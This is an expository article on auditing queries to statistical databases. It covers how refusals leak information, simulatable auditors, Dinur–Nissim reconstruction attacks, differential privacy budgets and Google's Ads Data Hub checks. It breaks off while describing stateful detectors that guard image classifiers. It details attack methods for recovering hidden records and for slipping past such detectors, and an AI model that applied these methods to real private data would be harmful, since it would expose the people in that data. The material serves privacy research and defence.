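Rules based on probabilities can leak in the same way. The slides for *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge Based Security Policies* describe a rule that rejects a query if the attacker would then assign a probability above 0.15 to the true value of the secret. Suppose the secret is someone's age, and the attacker thinks every age from 21 to 40 is equally likely. He asks whether it is between 25 and 30. If the true answer is no, fourteen ages remain, each with a probability of about 0.07, so the system can answer. If it is yes, six ages remain, each with a probability of about 0.17, so the system rejects the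 query. But the attacker can infer from the rejection that the answer is yes, so he still ends up with the probability of 0.17 that the rule was supposed to prevent.

An auditor could try to track what its refusals reveal. Shmatikov says it isn't clear how to include refusals in later decisions. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* proposes a method for sums, maxima, minima and some other statistics. The method derives everything that each refusal reveals and uses this information when auditing later queries, which turns the audit into a series of optimization problems.

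Keeping track would help in the interval example, because the auditor would have recorded that *d*₁ and *d*₂ were both very low or both very high, and would refuse the second query. It wouldn't help with the bonuses, because the first refusal discloses all three, and an answer would too. The auditor can protect the bonuses only if it would also refuse to give the maximum in some cases where the answer is harmless.

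A refusal reveals nothing beyond the earlier answers if the auditor would have made the same decision for every database in *C*. Audit Expert meets this condition because its decisions depend only on which records each sum covers. Kenthapadi and colleagues propose requiring something similar of auditors in general.

### Refusing harmless queries at random

A seemingly easier approach is to hide the harmful cases among random refusals. The auditor would refuse every harmful query and also refuse each harmless one with probability *p*, so that a refusal would not prove the query was harmful.

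The refusals would still leak information. In the attack on groups of four, the first person dropped has the maximum with probability 1/4. If the auditor refuses the next query, this probability rises to

(1/4) / (1/4 + (3/4)*p*) = 1/(1 + 3*p*).

With *p* = 0.1, it rises to 77%. With *p* = 0.5, it rises to 40%, even though the auditor refuses half of all harmless queries. The attacker learns something from a refusal unless *p* = 1, which means refusing every query.

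The attacker can also test whether a query is harmful by repeating it. If the auditor makes a new random choice each time, a harmless query with *p* = 0.5 has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being refused ten times in a row, so ten refusals almost certainly mean that the query is harmful. To prevent this, the auditor must remember its random refusals and repeat them when the same query comes back.

It then has to recognize the same query in different words. This is easy if queries are lists of record numbers, but in a rich enough query language it is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. For example, one query might count everyone over 60, and another might do the same but leave out the person with record number *n* if a certain program halts within *n* steps. The two queries agree on every possible database only if the program never halts, and Alan Turing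 proved in 1936 that no algorithm can always determine this. Dwork and Roth warn that auditing in general has a similar limit, because with a sufficiently rich query language there may be no procedure for deciding whether two queries form a differencing attack.

The auditor could instead run both queries and check whether they cover the same people in the actual database. But if the queries select people by their protected values, the auditor's decision would again depend on the data it is meant to hide.

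Even perfect recognition of equivalent queries wouldn't be enough, because different queries can test the same thing. Suppose a group of four people that includes Dan has a maximum of 9, and another group has a maximum of 4. The attacker asks for the maximum of the first group without Dan and is refused. He then asks for the maximum of the same three people plus one person from the second group. Nobody in the second group has more than 4, so if Dan doesn't have the 9, the answer is still 9 and is harmless. If Dan does have it, the answer is lower and would disclose his value. The new query is therefore harmful in the same case as the old one, but it covers different people, so the auditor makes a new random choice.

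The attacker can add any combination of the four people in the second group, which gives him sixteen queries, counting the original. If Dan doesn't have the 9 and *p* = 0.5, the chance that the auditor refuses all sixteen is 1 in 65,536.

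## Simulatable auditing: refusals that reveal nothing new

Kenthapadi and colleagues deal with refusals that leak information by making every refusal predictable. They call an auditor simulatable if someone who has never seen the data could make the same decisions. The auditor must decide whether to answer each new query from the query itself, the earlier queries and answers, and a publicly known probability distribution, without using the records or the true answer to the new query.

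Shmatikov defines the condition using a simulator, a second program that receives only the permitted information. The auditor is simulatable if some simulator makes the same decisions or, when the auditor makes random choices, refuses each query with the same probability. The idea comes from cryptography, where a person learns nothing from a message he could have produced himself.

A curator can guarantee this by running the auditor on a computer that holds the log of queries and answers but not the database. Then even the time the auditor takes to decide can't reveal anything new about the records.

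### Why such a refusal adds nothing

Let *h* be the query history and *C* the set of databases that fit it. Before the new query, the questioner gives each database *x* in *C* some probability Pr(*x* | *h*). If the auditor refuses, Bayes' rule gives

Pr(*x* | *h*, refusal) = Pr(refusal | *x*, *h*) × Pr(*x* | *h*) / Pr(refusal | *h*).

The decision doesn't depend on which database is the real one, so Pr(refusal | *x*, *h*) is the same for every *x* in *C* and equals Pr(refusal | *h*). The two cancel in Bayes' rule, which leaves Pr(*x* | *h*, refusal) = Pr(*x* | *h*), so the refusal doesn't change what the questioner believes about the database.

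This works for any starting beliefs, including those of a teacher who knows one of the pupils well. It also works for any number of refusals, because each one leaves the probabilities unchanged.

But simulatability alone doesn't protect anyone, since an auditor that answers every query is also simulatable. To be both simulatable and sound, an auditor has to check every answer the new query could have, given the history, and refuse if any of them would disclose a value. The true answer is always among those it checks, so any answer it releases doesn't disclose a value.

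A simulatable auditor that must prevent every full disclosure can't be more permissive than this. Suppose the true answer would disclose a value in only one of the databases in *C*. The auditor must make the same decision for every database in *C*, so it must either refuse for all of them or allow the disclosure in that one.

### The earlier attacks again

In the example of the three bonuses, the questioner knows that they add up to 15 and asks for the largest. The answer could be 5, which would disclose all three, so the auditor now refuses whatever the bonuses are. It therefore withholds a harmless answer when they are 2, 4 and 9, but the questioner learns nothing from the refusal when they are 5, 5 and 5.

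The auditor has to refuse to give the largest bonus after any total, since three equal bonuses could always have produced that total. Asking in the other order doesn't help. Once the questioner knows that the largest bonus is 9, a total of 27 would disclose all three, so the auditor refuses to give the total.

The attack on groups of four fails for a similar reason. After giving the maximum of four people, the auditor refuses every query about three of them, so the attacker can't tell whether the person he dropped has the highest value. He can still ask about two of the four. If the maximum is 9 for all four and 7 for those two, he learns that one of the other two has the 9, but not which one.

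With yes/no data, the auditor must refuse every sum, because everyone in the group might have a 1, and the sum would then reveal each person's value. To overcome limitations of the older definition, Kenthapadi introduced partial disclosure, which includes an allowance δ for very unlikely answers.

### Testing a few answers for a maximum

A maximum can be any real number, so the auditor can't test every possible answer separately. Kenthapadi and colleagues found that 2*l* + 1 tests are enough, where *l* is the number of earlier queries whose groups share at least one person with the new group. The auditor works as follows:

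1. Sort the answers to those *l* queries.
2. List the candidates: the *l* answers themselves, the midpoint between each neighbouring pair, one number below the lowest answer and one above the highest. That makes *l* + (*l* − 1) + 2 = 2*l* + 1.
3. Add each candidate to the history as if it were the new answer, and find every query's extreme elements, the people who could have its maximum. If some query has none, no database fits, so discard the candidate.
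4. Refuse if any remaining candidate leaves a query with exactly one extreme element. Otherwise, look up the true answer and release it.

These few tests are enough because finding extreme elements only involves comparing numbers. A new answer lowers the upper bound of everyone in the new group whose bound was higher. Each person's bound is one of the *l* earlier answers, unless they have never appeared in a query and have no bound yet. Who is an extreme element therefore depends only on which of the *l* answers are above, below or equal to the new one. If neighbouring answers on the list are 4 and 9, new answers of 5, 6.5 and 8.99 all produce the same extreme elements, so testing 6.5 covers every number between 4 and 9.

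If no earlier group overlaps with the new one, the auditor needs to test only one candidate, and it refuses only if the new group has one member.

The calculation is fast. With 100 earlier queries of 50 people each, all overlapping with the new group, the auditor runs 201 tests. Each test goes through about 5,000 entries twice, which makes roughly two million steps.

### An example with five people

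Suppose a questioner knows that the largest of five values, *x*₁ to *x*₅, is 10. The questioner asks for the largest of *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃. No possible answer would determine anyone's value, so the auditor answers. The questioner then asks for the larger of *x*₃ and *x*₄.

If the second answer was 10, the auditor can answer the third query. If the third answer were also 10, everyone's value would remain undetermined. If it were lower, either *x*₃ or *x*₄ could equal it, and either *x*₁ or *x*₂ could still be 10.

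If the second answer was 8, the first three values are at most 8, so *x*₄ or *x*₅ must be 10. The earlier answers are now 8 and 10, and the auditor tests five candidates:

| Candidate for the third answer | What it would disclose |
|---|---|
| 7 | *x*₅ = 10 |
| 8 | *x*₅ = 10 |
| 9 | *x*₄ = 9 and *x*₅ = 10 |
| 10 | *x*₄ = 10 |
| 11 | Nothing, because no value can exceed 10 and the auditor discards the candidate |

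One harmful candidate would be enough for a refusal, and here all four possible ones are harmful.

A rule that ignores the answers can't distinguish the two cases, because the three groups are the same in both. Since the second answer might be 8, the rule has to refuse the third query even when that answer was 10. The simulatable auditor can answer more queries because it uses the earlier answers, and this reveals nothing because the questioner has seen them too.

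By the same reasoning, after giving the maximum of a group *A*, the auditor refuses to give the maximum of another group *B* if exactly one member of *A* is missing from *B*, or exactly one member of *B* is missing from *A*. Otherwise it answers, as long as *B* has at least two people. A hospital can therefore release the highest blood pressure both among all patients and among those who received a treatment, provided at least two patients didn't receive it. A strict limit on overlap between queries would block this comparison.

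The auditor refuses even harmless queries if they leave out one person from an earlier group. If that group has 100 members, all with different values, and the questioner drops one at random, the true answer is harmless 99 times out of 100, but the auditor always refuses. A researcher has little use for such a query, although he might make one by accident when filtering patients on several attributes.

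### Sampling databases for sums

For sums of unbounded real numbers, Audit Expert is already simulatable and prevents full disclosure. Preventing partial disclosure takes much more work, because the auditor must determine how far each possible answer would shift the probabilities.

Kenthapadi and colleagues treat this geometrically. A database of *n* exam marks is a point in *n*-dimensional space, and since each mark lies between 0 and 100, the point lies in a cube. Each total the auditor releases restricts the point to a flat slice of the cube. The databases that fit all the answers form a polytope, a shape with flat sides.

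If every mark was equally likely to be anywhere in the range, every point in the polytope is equally likely to be the real database. The probability that a pupil has more than 90 is then the share of the polytope's volume in which that pupil's mark is above 90. For two pupils with a total of 98, the polytope is a line segment from (0, 98) to (98, 0). The first pupil's mark is above 90 on 8/98 of the segment, so the probability is 8.2%, as found earlier.

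When a new query arrives, the auditor does the following:

1. Draw many databases at random from the polytope.
2. For each sampled database, calculate the answer that it would give to the new query, and add this answer to the history.
3. Estimate the volumes needed to find the new probability for every record and every interval. Mark the sample as unsafe if the ratio to the initial probability leaves the permitted band for any of them.
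4. Refuse if more than a share δ/(2*T*) of the samples are unsafe, where *T* is the number of queries the guarantee has to cover.

The auditor never uses the real database to decide whether to refuse a query. But from the attacker's point of view, the real database is a random draw from the polytope, so the share of unsafe samples estimates the chance that the true answer is unsafe. If refusals leaked information, the attacker could rule out parts of the polytope, and this estimate would no longer be valid.

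The threshold is half of δ/*T* to allow for sampling error. If the chance of an unsafe answer is above δ/*T*, an auditor with a large enough sample refuses with probability at least 1 − δ/*T*. If the chance is δ/*T* or lower, the auditor may answer. In both cases the attacker wins the round with probability at most δ/*T*, so the attacker wins at least one of the *T* rounds with probability at most δ.

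### The cost in answers

This test can be very strict, as the example of the pupils' marks shows. Take λ = 0.2 and ten equal intervals as before, and suppose the first query asks for the total of thirty pupils' marks. Only totals between about 1,400 and 1,600 keep every ratio within the band, and the chance of getting one is roughly 50%. If the guarantee has to cover 100 queries with δ = 5%, the auditor can answer only if no more than 0.025% of its samples give unsafe answers. Roughly half of them would, so it refuses.

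With these settings, a group needs around 700 pupils before the auditor will release its total. To get totals for groups of thirty, the curator would have to raise λ to around 0.8, which would allow a probability of 10% to fall to 2% or rise to 50%. This auditor's usefulness therefore depends heavily on the size of the groups researchers care about. For national statistics, 700 people is a small group, but few schools have that many pupils in one year group.

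Nabar, Marthi and colleagues (2006) found in *Towards Robustness in Query Auditing* that auditors of sums on large databases refuse few queries. Linear algebra makes this plausible when the auditor guards only against full disclosure. With 1,000 records, the auditor can answer up to 999 sums of which none follows from the others. If the questioner chooses the groups of records at random, the auditor will almost certainly be able to answer all 999, because each new sum still leaves every value undetermined.

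After that, it has to refuse every sum that the questioner couldn't already calculate, since a thousandth independent equation would determine the whole database. A larger database only delays this point. Questioners don't choose groups at random, so refusals may come much sooner.

Nabar and colleagues also developed efficient auditors for maxima, alone or mixed with minima, under both full and partial disclosure. Auditing mixtures of sums and maxima is NP-hard.

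### The cost in computing time

The auditor for partial disclosure of sums takes a lot of computation. For 100 queries and δ = 5%, a standard bound on sampling error requires about 120,000 sampled databases per query, and the auditor must estimate a new set of probabilities for each database.

Estimating a volume in *n* dimensions takes far longer than Audit Expert's roughly *n*² steps per query. In 2003, László Lovász and Santosh Vempala published a method that was among the fastest of its time. Its number of steps grows roughly as *n*⁴, so estimating a single volume for 1,000 records takes about a trillion steps. A curator with a large database could hardly use these algorithms as they stand, even though theorists call them efficient because they run in polynomial time.

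Auditing is more manageable under a simpler definition of partial disclosure that ignores probabilities. The auditor only has to stop a questioner from narrowing a value down to too short an interval. To do this, it computes the lowest and highest value each record could have, given the answers so far. This is a linear programming problem, which means minimizing or maximizing a linear expression subject to linear constraints.

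With 1,000 records, this means solving 2,000 such problems for each query, and the earlier methods went through the whole log of answers every time. In *An Efficient Online Auditing Approach to Limit Private Data Disclosure*, Lu, Li and colleagues instead keep the bounds from the previous query and adjust them when a new one arrives. They describe this as the first practical solution for online auditing with intervals. Even with faster bounds, a refusal can still show that two values are both very low or both very high if the auditor tests only the true answer.

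### Letting refusals reveal a little

Simulatability is stricter than privacy requires. In the example of the three bonuses that add up to 15, an auditor could give the largest if it is above 6 and refuse otherwise. This decision uses the data, so a refusal reveals that no bonus is above 6 and, since any two then add up to at most 12, that each is at least 3. But it does not fully disclose anybody's bonus, and if the largest is 9, the auditor can give it. A simulatable auditor would refuse in both cases.

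This works only if the auditor sets the limit of 6 without looking at the bonuses. The auditor must also account for what the refusal revealed when it handles later queries, because an answer that is harmless on its own may be harmful to someone who knows that all three bonuses lie between 3 and 6.

*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014) provides a way to calculate what refusals reveal. In the bonus example, the refusal reveals a single range, from 3 to 6. Other refusals leave separate sets of possible databases, such as one where two values are both near 0 and another where both are near 100, and an auditor has to consider each set. This approach can answer some queries that a simulatable auditor would refuse, but its safety depends on calculating every leak correctly, whereas a simulatable auditor's refusals leak nothing.

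Belief-tracking policies keep the stricter condition but apply it to many kinds of questions. *Knowledge-based Security Policies*, a set of slides on joint work with Piotr Mardziel, Michael Hicks and Mudhakar Srivatsa, describes a system that tracks what an outsider knows about a secret as a probability distribution. A bank customer might specify, for example, that nobody may become more than 0.01% certain of a transaction's exact amount. If all amounts are equally likely, at least 10,000 must remain possible, which is a range of $100 in one-cent steps.

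To stop refusals from leaking information, the system checks the limit for every possible secret, not just the real one. In the earlier example, with an age from 21 to 40 and a limit of 15%, the system refuses to say whether the age is between 25 and 30, even when the age is outside that range.

An outsider can still ask whether the age is between 21 and 27, since either answer leaves at least seven possibilities. A "yes" leaves seven ages and a "no" leaves thirteen. Neither set can be split into two parts that both contain at least seven, so the system then refuses every question whose answer he doesn't already know.

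Tracking beliefs exactly soon becomes impractical. In the slides' example, the secret is a birthday and a year of birth, which the system stores as rectangles on a grid. A single question about whether the person is exactly 20, 30, 40, 50 or 60 years old increases the number of rectangles from 3 to 18, and the running time grows in proportion. The system therefore limits the number of regions and stores upper and lower bounds on the probabilities within each one. These bounds may overstate what the outsider could know but never understate it, so the approximation can cause unnecessary refusals but not unsafe answers.

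### What the guarantee assumes

The proof that refusals reveal nothing holds whatever the questioner initially believes. For partial disclosure, though, the safety of the answers still depends on the assumed distribution.

The distribution also has to come from outside the database. Suppose the curator estimates it from the payroll he is protecting, and one director earns $5 million. The director's salary will make the estimated range much wider, which may change the auditor's decisions. Its decisions would then depend on the protected data, and a refusal could reveal that someone in the company earns an unusual amount.

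An auditor can depend less on a single distribution by allowing for a family of them. The slides on belief tracking give the example of an outsider who knows that someone is between 30 and 60 and considers no age more than twice as likely as another. Under the 15% limit, an answer must leave at least 13 possible ages, compared with 7 if all ages were equally likely. Protecting against a wider range of beliefs therefore means refusing more queries.

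*Epistemic privacy* (2008) applies a similar approach to auditing after the fact. It treats a sensitive statement as private if learning the answer could not make any user whose prior knowledge fits the stated assumptions more confident that the statement is true. Losing confidence doesn't count as a breach, so if the sensitive statement is that Mr. X has schizophrenia, a count of zero is acceptable, although the band of ratios would rule out that answer.

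The paper gives efficient tests for users who regard the records as independent. For some other families of beliefs, it proves no efficient test exists unless P = NP, which would mean that NP-complete problems have fast algorithms. Independence is a questionable assumption for many databases, since relatives share diseases and colleagues share pay scales.

The auditor also has to keep one history for all users, because users with separate histories could pool their answers. A user may then get a refusal he couldn't have predicted, since he hasn't seen what the others asked. He can learn something about their queries and answers from the refusal, but nothing about the records beyond what he would know if he had seen the whole history.

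The auditor treats the data as fixed. If a department releases its total payroll in June and again in July, and one professor leaves in between, subtracting one total from the other gives her salary, even though both queries used the same words. The auditor can prevent this by logging the members of each group instead of the wording of each query.

If a professor gets a raise instead, the group stays the same but the old equation no longer describes the current data. The auditor must treat the old and new salaries as two separate unknowns. The difference between the totals reveals the size of the raise but neither salary, so an auditor that protects only salaries would release both totals.

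## Noisy answers and query budgets in place of refusals

A simulatable auditor that must prevent every full disclosure can't answer any count over yes/no data, but a curator who adds a random error to each count can. If the count for thirty people comes back as 30, the true number may be 27 or 29, so the answer doesn't prove that any one person's value is yes.

According to *Side-channel attacks on query-based data anonymization* (2021), interest in systems that answer queries over private data died down until 2006, when differential privacy brought formal guarantees for noisy answers. In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim had shown the minimum noise needed to protect privacy.

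### Too little noise

Dinur and Nissim modelled a database as *n* yes/no values. For each query, a user picks a group of these values, and the curator returns the number of "yes" values in the group with some error. They proved that if the errors are much smaller than √*n*, an attacker can reconstruct nearly the whole database in polynomial time.

Suppose a database holds the diagnoses of 100 people, and an attacker has asked how many people are sick in every possible group. Every answer is off by at most 1. He looks for any list of 100 diagnoses that fits all the answers to within 1. Such a list can wrongly mark at most two healthy people as sick. If it marked three, it would give a count of 3 for that group, but the true count is 0, so the curator's answer was at most 1 and the list would be off by at least 2. By the same argument, the list can mark at most two sick people as healthy, so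 the attacker gets at least 96 diagnoses right. In general, errors of up to *E* leave him with at most 4*E* mistakes.

This attack needs 2¹⁰⁰ queries, so Dinur and Nissim use random groups instead. If a list is wrong about 1,000 people out of 10,000, a random group includes about 500 of those 1,000. Even if the mistakes in the two directions largely cancel, the list's count for the group is typically off by about √1,000/2, or 16. If the curator's errors never exceed 3, the answers for most random groups rule the list out. There are 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible lists, but each query eliminates most of the remaining bad ones, so a number of queries proportional to *n* is enough. The attacker can find a good list by linear programming, allowing fractional values between 0 and 1 and rounding them at the end.

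The required noise distorts answers most in small databases. For 10,000 people, √*n* is 100, which is 2% of a count of 5,000. For 100 people, it is 10, which is 20% of a count of 50. Dinur and Nissim also showed that noise slightly above √*n* can be enough, and that about √*T* suffices against an attacker limited to *T* steps. A curator who limits the number of queries can therefore add less noise.

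### Recovering 400 hidden labels

In *AuditLock*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) measured how quickly exact answers reveal a database's contents. They consider a statistical office that tests synthetic data against a protected sample of real records. An analyst knows whose records are in the sample but not each record's yes/no label, and the office gives him only averages.

Each query gives every record a random plus or minus sign and returns the average of the signed labels, counting "yes" as +1 and "no" as −1. The signs are set in advance, so the analyst doesn't adapt. He then estimates the labels by least squares, a standard way of fitting unknown values to equations. With 400 records, the results were:

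| Queries answered | Labels recovered |
|---|---|
| 40 (0.1*n*) | 64% on average |
| 200 (0.5*n*) | 84% on average, never all of them |
| 360 (0.9*n*) | All of them in half of the runs |
| 400 (*n*) | All of them in every run |

Guessing each label by coin flip would get 50% right. An analyst who also uses the fact that every label lies between −1 and +1 needs fewer queries. In 20 runs at each of three sample sizes, a linear program with this constraint recovered every label in at least 90% of runs with 0.55*n* queries, where *n* is the number of records, and in all runs with 0.6*n*. For 400 records, that is 220 and 240 queries. Audit Expert, which treats values as unbounded, would almost certainly report no disclosure before the 400th query.

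Rounding the averages to steps of 0.3/√*n* didn't help much, only delaying full recovery to 0.7*n* queries. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3/√*n* worked much better, allowing full recovery in at most one run out of twenty even at 1.2*n* queries. For 400 records, this noise is 0.015 on the average, or 6 on the signed total, which fits Dinur and Nissim's scale of √*n*. But these figures count only complete recovery, and an analyst who can't recover every label may still recover most of them.

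An analyst who has recovered the labels can submit a candidate that looks them up, and the audit may approve it even though it is useless for people outside the sample. Opoku and Banahene conclude that the office should count and cap queries, and treat a sample as used up after about *n*/2 adaptive queries answered at full precision.

### Differential privacy

Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced differential privacy in 2006. The definition compares the answers a curator might give with and without a change to one person's record. As Haeberlen, Pierce and Narayan, in *Differential Privacy Under Fire* (2011), state it, a randomized method *q* is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases *b* and *b′* that differ in one row and any set *S* of outputs,

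Pr[*q*(*b*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*q*(*b′*) ∈ *S*].

A smaller ε means more privacy. The definition doesn't refer to what the questioner believes, so the curator, unlike the auditor for partial disclosure, doesn't have to assume a distribution for the data.

The usual way to answer a count query is to add noise *x* from the Laplace distribution, whose density is proportional to exp(−ε|*x*|). One person can change a count by at most 1, which changes the density at any answer by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 0.1, the answer is within 10 of the true count about 63% of the time and within 30 about 95% of the time.

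The noise must grow with the effect one person's record can have on the answer. Haeberlen and colleagues describe a questioner who tries to overwhelm the noise with a query that returns 1,000 if John Doe is over 40 and 0 otherwise. John Doe's record can change this answer by 1,000, so the curator adds 1,000 times as much noise as it would if his record could change the answer by only 1.

The differencing attack on the sickle cell trait fails too. Only the count that includes X depends on X's record. If ε = 0.1 and the attacker initially gives X a 50% chance of having the trait, the two answers can raise this to at most 52.5%, as long as the other records tell the attacker nothing about X. The attacker also can't learn anything from a refusal, because he doesn't get one.

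But he can ask the first question again and average the answers. The curator therefore has to keep track of the total loss.

### Adding up the losses

Suppose the questioner asks *k* queries, with privacy losses of ε₁ to ε*ₖ*. The probability of a series of answers is the product of the probabilities of each answer given the earlier ones. Once the earlier answers are fixed, so is the next query, even if the questioner chose it after seeing them. Changing one person's record therefore multiplies the *i*th factor by at most e^ε*ᵢ*, and the whole product by at most e^(ε₁ + … + ε*ₖ*). So the total privacy loss is at most the sum of the individual losses, however the questioner adapts.

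If an attacker asks the question about the trait twenty times, at ε = 0.1 each, the total privacy loss is at most 2. That could raise the attacker's confidence from 50% to at most 88%.

The simple sum often overstates the total loss, because random losses in different directions partly cancel. If the curator accepts a small probability δ of a larger loss, the total grows roughly with √*k* instead of *k*. For 10,000 counts at ε = 0.01 each, the simple sum is 100, which guarantees practically nothing. With δ at one in a million, a standard theorem gives a total of about 6.3. The Laplace noise on each count has a scale of 100, which equals √*n* for a database of 10,000 people. The noise needed to answer as many queries as there are records is therefore close to the minimum that Dinur and Nissim found.

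The questioner may also want to use earlier answers to choose how accurate each new answer is, and therefore how much privacy loss it causes. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, pointed out that existing theorems for adding up losses required each loss to be fixed in advance. They introduced the privacy filter, a rule that stops the exchange before the total loss exceeds a preset limit, even when the individual losses are chosen adaptively. The simple sum works as a filter because the argument about products still holds. Filters based on the slower √*k* growth are harder to construct, and *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (2022) criticizes the first ones for their large constants.

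### Refusing when the budget runs out

A curator can now set a privacy budget, which is a fixed limit on the total privacy loss. He subtracts each query's loss from the budget and refuses any query whose loss would exceed what is left. These refusals still depend on past queries, but the curator doesn't check whether a particular answer would disclose anything, so he may refuse harmless queries too.

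Google Cloud's *Restrict data access using analysis rules* gives an example from BigQuery, a service for querying large datasets. The data owner sets an ε budget of 25.6, and a user runs a query with ε = 10 three times. BigQuery answers twice and blocks the third query because it would bring the total to 30. The user could have predicted this from the budget and the ε values alone, so the refusal is simulatable and the user learns nothing about the data from it. These values are only for illustration, since e¹⁰ is about 22,000 and Google Cloud warns that real values should be much smaller.

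A refusal can reveal private data if the amount a query uses from the budget depends on the data. Suppose the budget is 1 and a query uses 0.5 if John Doe has watched an adult film and 0.1 if he hasn't. The questioner then asks a query that uses 0.6. The system refuses it only if he has watched one, so the refusal reveals this despite the noise on the answers. The early auditors had the same flaw. Haeberlen and colleagues' system, Fuzz, prevents it by calculating the amount from the text of the query before running it on the database.

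Running time can also leak information. A questioner can submit a query that always returns zero but takes an hour if John Doe has watched an adult film and less than a second otherwise. Fuzz prevents this by giving the computation on each row a fixed amount of time. If the computation takes too long, Fuzz stops it and uses a default value. If it finishes early, Fuzz waits until the time is up.

This scheme sets one budget for the whole database rather than one for each user, in case users pool their answers. Haeberlen and colleagues say that once the budget is used up, the curator must never answer another query about that database.

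Companies are reluctant to accept this. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, offers customers who regularly bring in new data the option to renew the budget every calendar month. *QueryCheetah* (2024) notes that monthly resets at Amazon and LinkedIn can invalidate the guarantee in the long run. The renewed budget protects new records as intended, but it doesn't account for earlier queries about old ones. If a person's record stays the same for a year and the monthly budget is 1, the total loss can reach 12, and e¹² is more than 160,000.

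### What adaptive questions cost

Privacy losses can be added up even when queries are adaptive, but there is a limit on how many adaptive queries any curator can answer accurately. In work on this limit, the database is a random sample of *n* people, and an answer is accurate if it is true of the population, not just of the sample.

If the questioner writes down all his queries before the curator draws the sample, the limit on their number is very large. With a sample of 10,000 people, the curator can report the exact sample averages for 10¹⁹ yes/no questions, with less than a 1% chance that any of them is more than five percentage points from the truth.

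One adaptive query can be enough to make the exact sample average badly wrong about the population. Suppose the sample has 1,000 patients, and the questioner makes up 1,000 rules that guess by coin flip who has a disease. He asks what share of patients each rule gets right, and the answers are all close to 50%. He then reverses every rule that scored below 50% and combines all the rules by majority vote. If he asks how accurate the vote is, the answer from the sample is about 79%, but the vote is right for only 50% of people outside the sample.

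Noise helps because it hides the small deviations from 50% that the questioner exploits. With suitable noise, an efficient method can answer nearly *n*² adaptive queries. Hardt and Ullman proved in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (2014) that no efficient method can answer more than about *n*³. Their proof assumes, as most cryptography does, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

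The proof describes an attacker who works in rounds:

1. He asks about *n*² queries built from a fingerprinting code, a tool originally designed to trace leaked copies of digital content. If the answers are accurate, he can work out one record in the sample from them.
2. He leaves that record out of later queries and repeats the process to find another.
3. After almost *n* rounds, he knows nearly the whole sample. The curator has only a few unknown records left to rely on, so the attacker can easily find a query that gets a badly wrong answer.

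The queries also contain information about people outside the sample, which the curator could use to defend against the attack. The attacker encrypts this information, so the proof needs one-way functions.

A curator who avoids the wrong answers for that long reveals almost every record. Hardt and Ullman call such a method "blatantly non-private". In 2015, Thomas Steinke and Jonathan Ullman lowered the limit to about *n*², which matches what noise can achieve. For 1,000 people, that is roughly a million queries, compared with an exponential number when the questioner doesn't adapt.

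A curator with unlimited computing power can answer exponentially many adaptive queries in some cases, but Hardt and Ullman show that such a curator fails after about *n*³ queries on *n* records if each record has enough attributes. They mention genetic studies, which often record millions of genome positions for a few hundred patients.

All this assumes that the people in the sample are independent of one another. If they aren't, some questions have no good answer even without adaptation. For example, every record in a sample might depend on one shared event, and the curator can't tell from a single sample how common that event is. *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries* (Rapoport, Cohen and Stemmer, 2025) therefore studies only concentrated queries, meaning those whose average over a freshly drawn sample would almost always be close to the true value. Without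 adaptation, the curator could answer each of these queries with its exact average over the sample.

They prove that when queries can adapt to earlier answers, adding independent noise from any fixed distribution works for only about *n* queries. Their attack uses samples with many repeated records, such as 10,000 records made up of 100 distinct ones that each appear 100 times. Each query assigns a random 0 or 1 to each possible version of one distinct record, so it can change the average by at most 0.01, which makes it concentrated. Over many queries, the attacker keeps a score for each possible version until the real one's score stands out.

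They also give a simpler analysis of a known method of adding noise that reaches this limit, apart from logarithmic factors. For 10,000 records, correlations can reduce the number of safe queries from on the order of 100 million to on the order of 10,000. Rapoport and colleagues leave open whether a method that does more than add noise could do better.

### A system that compares results

Google still uses both approaches in Ads Data Hub, which lets advertisers analyse data on who saw and clicked on their ads. Google's *Privacy checks in Ads Data Hub* describes a limit on how often a customer can access a given piece of data, a minimum group size, and a choice between difference checks and noise.

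Difference checks compare new results with the customer's earlier ones. Google's *Difference checks* gives the example of a campaign with 400 users in one job and 401 in the next. The system drops the second figure because it differs from the first by a single user. If the total over all rows is too similar to an earlier total, the system drops the whole result.

The check depends on which users are in each group as well as how many. Two groups of the same size pass if they have no users in common, while results from two campaigns may fail if many of the same people saw both. The decision therefore depends on protected data, so the refusal isn't simulatable. Google's *Privacy checks* says that customers get a message when the system filters a row. If the group is clearly large enough, a customer can infer from the message that the group shares most of its users with another group, which the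 counts alone might not have revealed.

Difference checks are also inconvenient because repeating a query gives the system more history to compare with, and a change in the underlying data can make it block a report that used to work. Google now calls difference checks a "legacy alternative" to noise and says they often remove a lot of data unpredictably.

In noise mode, the system caps each user's contribution and adds noise in proportion to the cap. It also drops rows with fewer than about 20 users, compared with about 50 under difference checks. In one example, a true count of 35 becomes 38. Averaging ten such answers would cut the typical error to about a third, so the system limits repetition. Google's *Noise injection* advises customers to compute the same result no more than ten times, because the system begins to block their jobs after that.

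To enforce this limit, the system has to recognize a repeated query even when it is worded differently. It treats two conditions as the same if they have the same values for all users in some group. The refusal therefore depends on the data again, so a customer whose job is blocked could in principle learn that two conditions pick out exactly the same people.

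## How stateful detectors recognise a suspicious query

Google's noise mode has to recognize a repeated question even when it is reworded. A stateful detector in front of a classifier has a looser version of this task, which is to detect when a new image is almost the same as an earlier one. Its designer has to decide how similar the images must be for the query to count as suspicious.

Apart from the classifier it protects, Feng breaks such a detector into four parts:

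- The feature extractor turns each input into a description that is easy to compare, such as a short list of numbers.
- The query store holds the descriptions of past inputs, up to some limit.
- The similarity procedure measures the distance between the new description and the closest stored ones.
- The action follows if this distance is below the similarity threshold. Usually the detector refuses the query or bans the account.

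The simplest feature extractor leaves the pixels unchanged, but the distance between two images' pixel values is a poor measure of how similar they look to a person. A colour photograph of 32 × 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Adding 0.05 to each number makes the picture slightly brighter but moves it a distance of 0.05 × √3,072 ≈ 2.77, much farther than a typical attack step. Chen and colleagues found that attackers could get past such a detector by slightly rotating or shifting their images. Storing complete images also uses space and puts customers' privacy at risk.

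### A learned measure of similarity

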